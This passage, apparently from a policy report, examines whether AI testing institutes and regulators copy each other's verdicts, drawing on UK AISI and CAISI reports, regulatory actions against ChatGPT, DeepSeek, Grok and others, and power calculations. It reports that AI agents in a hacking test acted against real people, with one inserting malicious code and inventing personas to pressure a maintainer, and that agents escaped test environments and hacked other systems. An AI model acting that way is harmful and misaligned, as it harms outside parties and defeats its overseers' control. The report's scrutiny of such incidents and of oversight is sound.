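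The joint report on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that the British and American institutes tested together in July 2026, shows how the order of findings can affect the impression a report gives. AI Security Institute and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) begins with the finding that the model was significantly worse at hacking than the leading models. Further down, the institutes report that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and conclude that it could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself once it had access to their networks. Without changing any results, an institute could lead with the comparison to avoid alarm or with the attack to give a warning.

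Silence is easier to document in the American case, though it does not look like herding. The government's AI-testing centre was told to pause publishing while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. Budd (2026), a Republican senator who asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing, explained that the order sets up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides when developers and researchers may see the results.

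The joint report on Kimi K3 appeared six weeks after the reported instruction. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, noted in 2025 that the president's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results. Budd praised CAISI's work for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". If the centre can publish on Chinese models but not on American ones, the likely reasons are politics and national security, since a detailed account of what the strongest American models can do might help an attacker. However, Khanna complained that the centre had also stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the plan had requested.

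Delay would be the hardest of the three to interpret. If institutes herd, they should take longer to publish results that contradict an earlier report than results that agree with it. But a careful tester would also spend longer checking a surprising result. To tell herding from careful checking, a researcher would need to know what the staff did in the extra weeks.

Disagreement can also disappear before anyone writes a report. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. If a developer fixes a fault the institute reported privately, the institute has no reason to condemn the released model. The public then sees no dissent, although the institute acted on its own evidence and may have prevented harm.

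### How the British institute reported its own accident

In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed a failure of its own. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm outside the test.

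The institute admitted that it had given the agents open access to the internet, had not watched them closely enough, and had been too slow to reconsider these choices as models improved. It also named the models responsible, Anthropic's Mythos 5 for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Publishing this suggests that the institute cared about more than avoiding blame and keeping developers happy.

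The institute may not have had much choice, however, because somebody would probably have told the story anyway. The agent's proposed code was on a public website, and the institute had to notify GitHub, which runs the site, and the people the agent had contacted.

The institute also pointed out that its settings had been common practice in AI testing and that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported incidents too. This resembles the excuse that the audience accepts in Scharfstein and Stein's model, that the same thing misled other able people. It may also be a good explanation. If every tester used the same settings, the institute was no more careless than the others, and readers needed to know that the risk extended beyond one laboratory.

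The White House's request is enough to explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 a few weeks later, so the decision need not have been punishment for the report. The institute plans to have METR, a non-profit evaluator, review the incident independently. METR's reviewers also depend on developers for access, and they will have to decide how harshly to judge a fellow tester.

### Two estimates for one model

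The two institutes have come closest to disagreeing publicly over DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the leading American models. In July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put it five months behind on a set of short hacking tasks.

These estimates do not contradict each other, because CAISI averaged results from hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, while the British institute tested only hacking. On a longer simulated attack, the British testers found that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model released seven months before it. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the institutes would have disagreed if they had measured the same thing. The British report does not compare its estimate with the American one,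 so neither institute had to explain the difference.

The British institute evidently felt free to publish a different number. This is only weak evidence against herding, because the reports differed in scope, so few readers would have taken the number as dissent. Other bodies may have disagreed more openly, but in these reports neither institute reversed a judgment the other had made.

CAISI contradicted DeepSeek, whose own results suggested that its model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which is good protection against selecting the ones that would make a Chinese model look weak. An institute could make the same kind of commitment to show that it was not copying others.

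The British and American institutes have often published together, which avoids the question of who copies whom. They issued joint reports on models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, and again on Kimi K3. A joint report lets them pool their evidence. This avoids the main loss when verdicts come in sequence, which is that the second institute may copy the first and disregard its own evidence. But a joint report can also hide disagreement, as in Visser and Swank's model of the united front. If the American team had thought Kimi K3 more dangerous than the British team did, the published text would not show it.

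Agreement between the two institutes is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they share tools, and a fault in a shared tool could mislead both. CAISI ran parts of its DeepSeek evaluation with Inspect, a program developed by the British institute and used by several other national institutes. The simulated company network in the Kimi K3 report also appears in the British institute's own evaluations.

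A 2024 exercise shows how testers can converge for good reasons and still get a distorted result. Institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested the same model, Llama 3.1-405B, on a set of school mathematics problems. According to NIST, the American team measured 96.4 per cent and the British team 94.8 per cent. Singapore's team first measured 89.9 per cent, and then 96.2 per cent after debugging.

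Testers can correct a faulty test without herding, but they may look hardest for faults in whichever result stands out. Suppose two institutes have made mistakes that happen to bring their scores close together, while a third has measured correctly. If only the third checks its work, it may keep adjusting its test until its score matches the others. The director of Institute B would face this temptation after her network test contradicted Institute A, even if she cared only about the truth. The three institutes discussed registering their methods before testing, which would make such adjustments visible.

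Developers want the institutes to become more alike. Raconteur, a business magazine, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had objected to differences between British and American tests. Common standards would make results easier to compare, but agreement between the institutes would be less informative.

### When several regulators act against the same company

Regulators with legal powers have left a clearer trail of dates, and their actions do come in clusters.

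| Product or company | Early action | Later action | Main legal grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Italy's data protection authority blocks it, 31 March | Canada opens an investigation, 4 April. Spain does so on 13 April, when European authorities also set up a task force. | Data protection law, including the lack of a legal basis for using people's data in training and the lack of age checks |
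| DeepSeek, 2025 | Italy blocks it, 30 January | DeepSeek halts new downloads in South Korea at the regulator's urging, 15 February. Berlin's authority reports the app to Apple and Google, 27 June. | Data protection law, including rules on informing users and on sending data to China |
| Grok's sexualised images, 2026 | Indonesia blocks it, 10 January | Malaysia blocks it, 11 January. Britain opens an investigation on 12 January, California on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January. | Laws on online safety, obscenity and child abuse images |
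| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI, June | The US Federal Trade Commission begins a probe of both companies in the summer. Eight more states sue OpenAI, 14 October. The European Commission plans formal investigations. | Consumer protection law in the United States, the AI Act in Europe |

The obvious alternative explanation to herding is that regulators all responded to the same event, and this fits the Grok case well. In the first days of January, users of the social network X were asking the chatbot to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Any regulator could see the evidence without relying on another's judgment.

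Indonesia's decision did not start the Malaysian case, although Malaysia's decision came a day later and took the same form. The Malaysian regulator had already sent notices to X on 3 and 8 January and said that the replies were inadequate. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, had also contacted X on 5 January. Indonesia's example may have made it easier for Malaysia to choose a complete block.

A shared event explains the ChatGPT cluster less fully. On 20 March 2023 a fault exposed some users' chat titles and payment details, and Italy acted 11 days later, but its main objections concerned how OpenAI had collected data and treated users all along. Other authorities could have raised these objections at any time since the product's launch in November 2022, but several announced their inquiries only in the two weeks after Italy's order.

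The dates cannot show whether Italy prompted the Canadian, French and Spanish authorities to act. France's authority was also examining complaints about ChatGPT by mid-April. If all three had ignored Italy and each responded to the March fault on a random day between 20 March and 13 April, there would still have been about a 16 per cent chance that they would all act after the Italian order.

If the other regulators did follow Italy, they did so only in part, asking questions about ChatGPT without blocking it. An official might reasonably do this on learning that a colleague has found a possible breach of a law they share. An official who feared blame would do the same, because an inquiry is easy to open and protects her from the charge that she did nothing. Neither official has set aside her own evidence, so the cluster of inquiries may show blame avoidance without showing reputational herding.

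OpenAI also had no legal base in the EU at the time, so no single national authority took the lead under European data protection law. Each authority could act alone, which made a cluster of separate inquiries more likely whatever the officials' motives were.

The DeepSeek cases were spread over five months and relied on different evidence. Italy acted when the company replied that European law did not apply to it. South Korea's regulator examined the app and reported in April that the app had sent users' data abroad without their consent. Berlin's authority concentrated on transfers to China and first asked the company to withdraw the app voluntarily. The app's sudden popularity in late January explains why so many authorities looked at it at once, and the later actions seem to have come from separate inquiries.

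The American and European actions of 2026 had at least two causes. Eight state attorneys general alleged that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children, Tech Policy Press reported in October. The July break-in at Hugging Face cannot have started the states' campaign, because Florida had already sued in June. The European Commission's interest seems to come from the break-ins. The Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Federal Trade Commission asked both companies about safety incidents and privacy, CBS News reported, so its inquiry overlaps with the others.

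Eight states suing on the same day must have coordinated. Unlike states that copy an earlier lawsuit, they could share evidence and costs before committing themselves. Coordinating also meant that no state would be blamed alone if the case failed. Most state attorneys general are elected, and suing an unpopular company can earn them credit as well as protect them from blame.

All these clusters consist of warnings. This fits the prediction that regulators copy warnings more readily than clearances, but a regulator that reviews a product and finds no problem rarely announces it.

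### Why statistics cannot yet decide

Data from the drug committees can be used to estimate how many verdicts a statistical test for copying among AI bodies would need. Unanimity on the drug committees fell from 44.5 to 32.1 per cent when the voting order changed, apparently because of the change. Suppose AI bodies answered some questions in turn and others at the same time, and copying made as much difference. A researcher could then calculate how many questions would be needed under each rule for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false positive.

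n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of unanimity. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk of a false positive, and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of success. With the drug committees' rates, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.247 + 0.218) / 0.0154 ≈ 237

A slightly more exact formula gives 240 questions under each rule, so the researcher would need about 480 in all. Collecting them would take 24 years if AI bodies jointly answered 20 such questions a year. With 20 questions under each rule, the researcher could reliably detect only a fall in unanimity from 44.5 per cent to below 10 per cent.

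Even 480 questions are probably too few. Detecting an effect half as large would require about 990 questions under each rule. Answers about the same AI model are also related, since a model that is good at hacking may also be good at deceiving its users. If testers asked five questions about each model and the answers had a correlation of 0.3, the researcher would need 2.2 times as many questions, or about 530 under each rule.

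The small number of institutes also makes copying harder to detect. On a committee of 13, one changed vote can turn a divided result into a unanimous one, so a little copying has a large effect. With two institutes, copying can change only one verdict at a time. If they would agree 70 per cent of the time working separately, and copying raised this to 79 per cent, detecting the difference would take about 365 questions under each rule.

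Even a positive result would not separate informational from reputational herding, any more than the drug committees' votes did.

### Records that would allow a test

Institutes could learn more from far fewer cases if they kept better records. The most useful record would be three dated statements for each AI model. The testers would write the first, on what their own results indicated, before seeing anyone else's conclusion. They would write the second, a confidential opinion, after reading the other institutes' reports. The third would be the published statement.

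If the testers change their minds after reading another institute's report, their confidential opinion will show it, so any gap between that opinion and the published verdict comes from something other than evidence.

A few such gaps would be informative. If institutes hid their real opinion in one in ten cases where their tests contradicted an earlier verdict, checking 29 of these contradictions would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one hidden opinion. In the two-manager example, the second institute's tests contradict the first's verdict three times in eight, so it would take about 77 verdicts to collect 29 contradictions. That is still a lot for one institute, but several could reach that number within a few years by combining their records.

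Researchers would need other records to prove that a gap reflected concern for reputation, because a minister might have ordered the change.

| Record | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Drafts, with the name of whoever changed them | Whether testers, managers or ministers softened the conclusion |
| Requests and instructions from governments and developers | Whether political or commercial pressure explains the change |
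| A list of the tests, software and company documents used | How much agreement comes from common evidence |
| The dates when testing ended and when staff first saw another body's conclusion | Whether contradictory results take longer to publish |
| Models tested without a published report | Whether silence is more common after a contradictory result |
| Where staff worked before and afterwards | Whether dissent helps or hurts a tester's career |

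Some of this is close to what institutes already do. CAISI fixed its tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance, and the British institute kept full transcripts of its agents' behaviour, which let it reconstruct the July incident. An institute could also publish a digital fingerprint of its first statement, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but would no longer match if anyone altered it. Outsiders could then check years later that the statement was genuine.

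The confidential opinion is the hardest part to protect. Governments may resist ever releasing such records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes how the White House withheld key documents about its voluntary testing scheme from a non-profit organisation, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit. Releasing confidential opinions too early would also be a problem. A tester who expected her minister or a future employer to read her opinion within months would be no more candid in it than in the published report.
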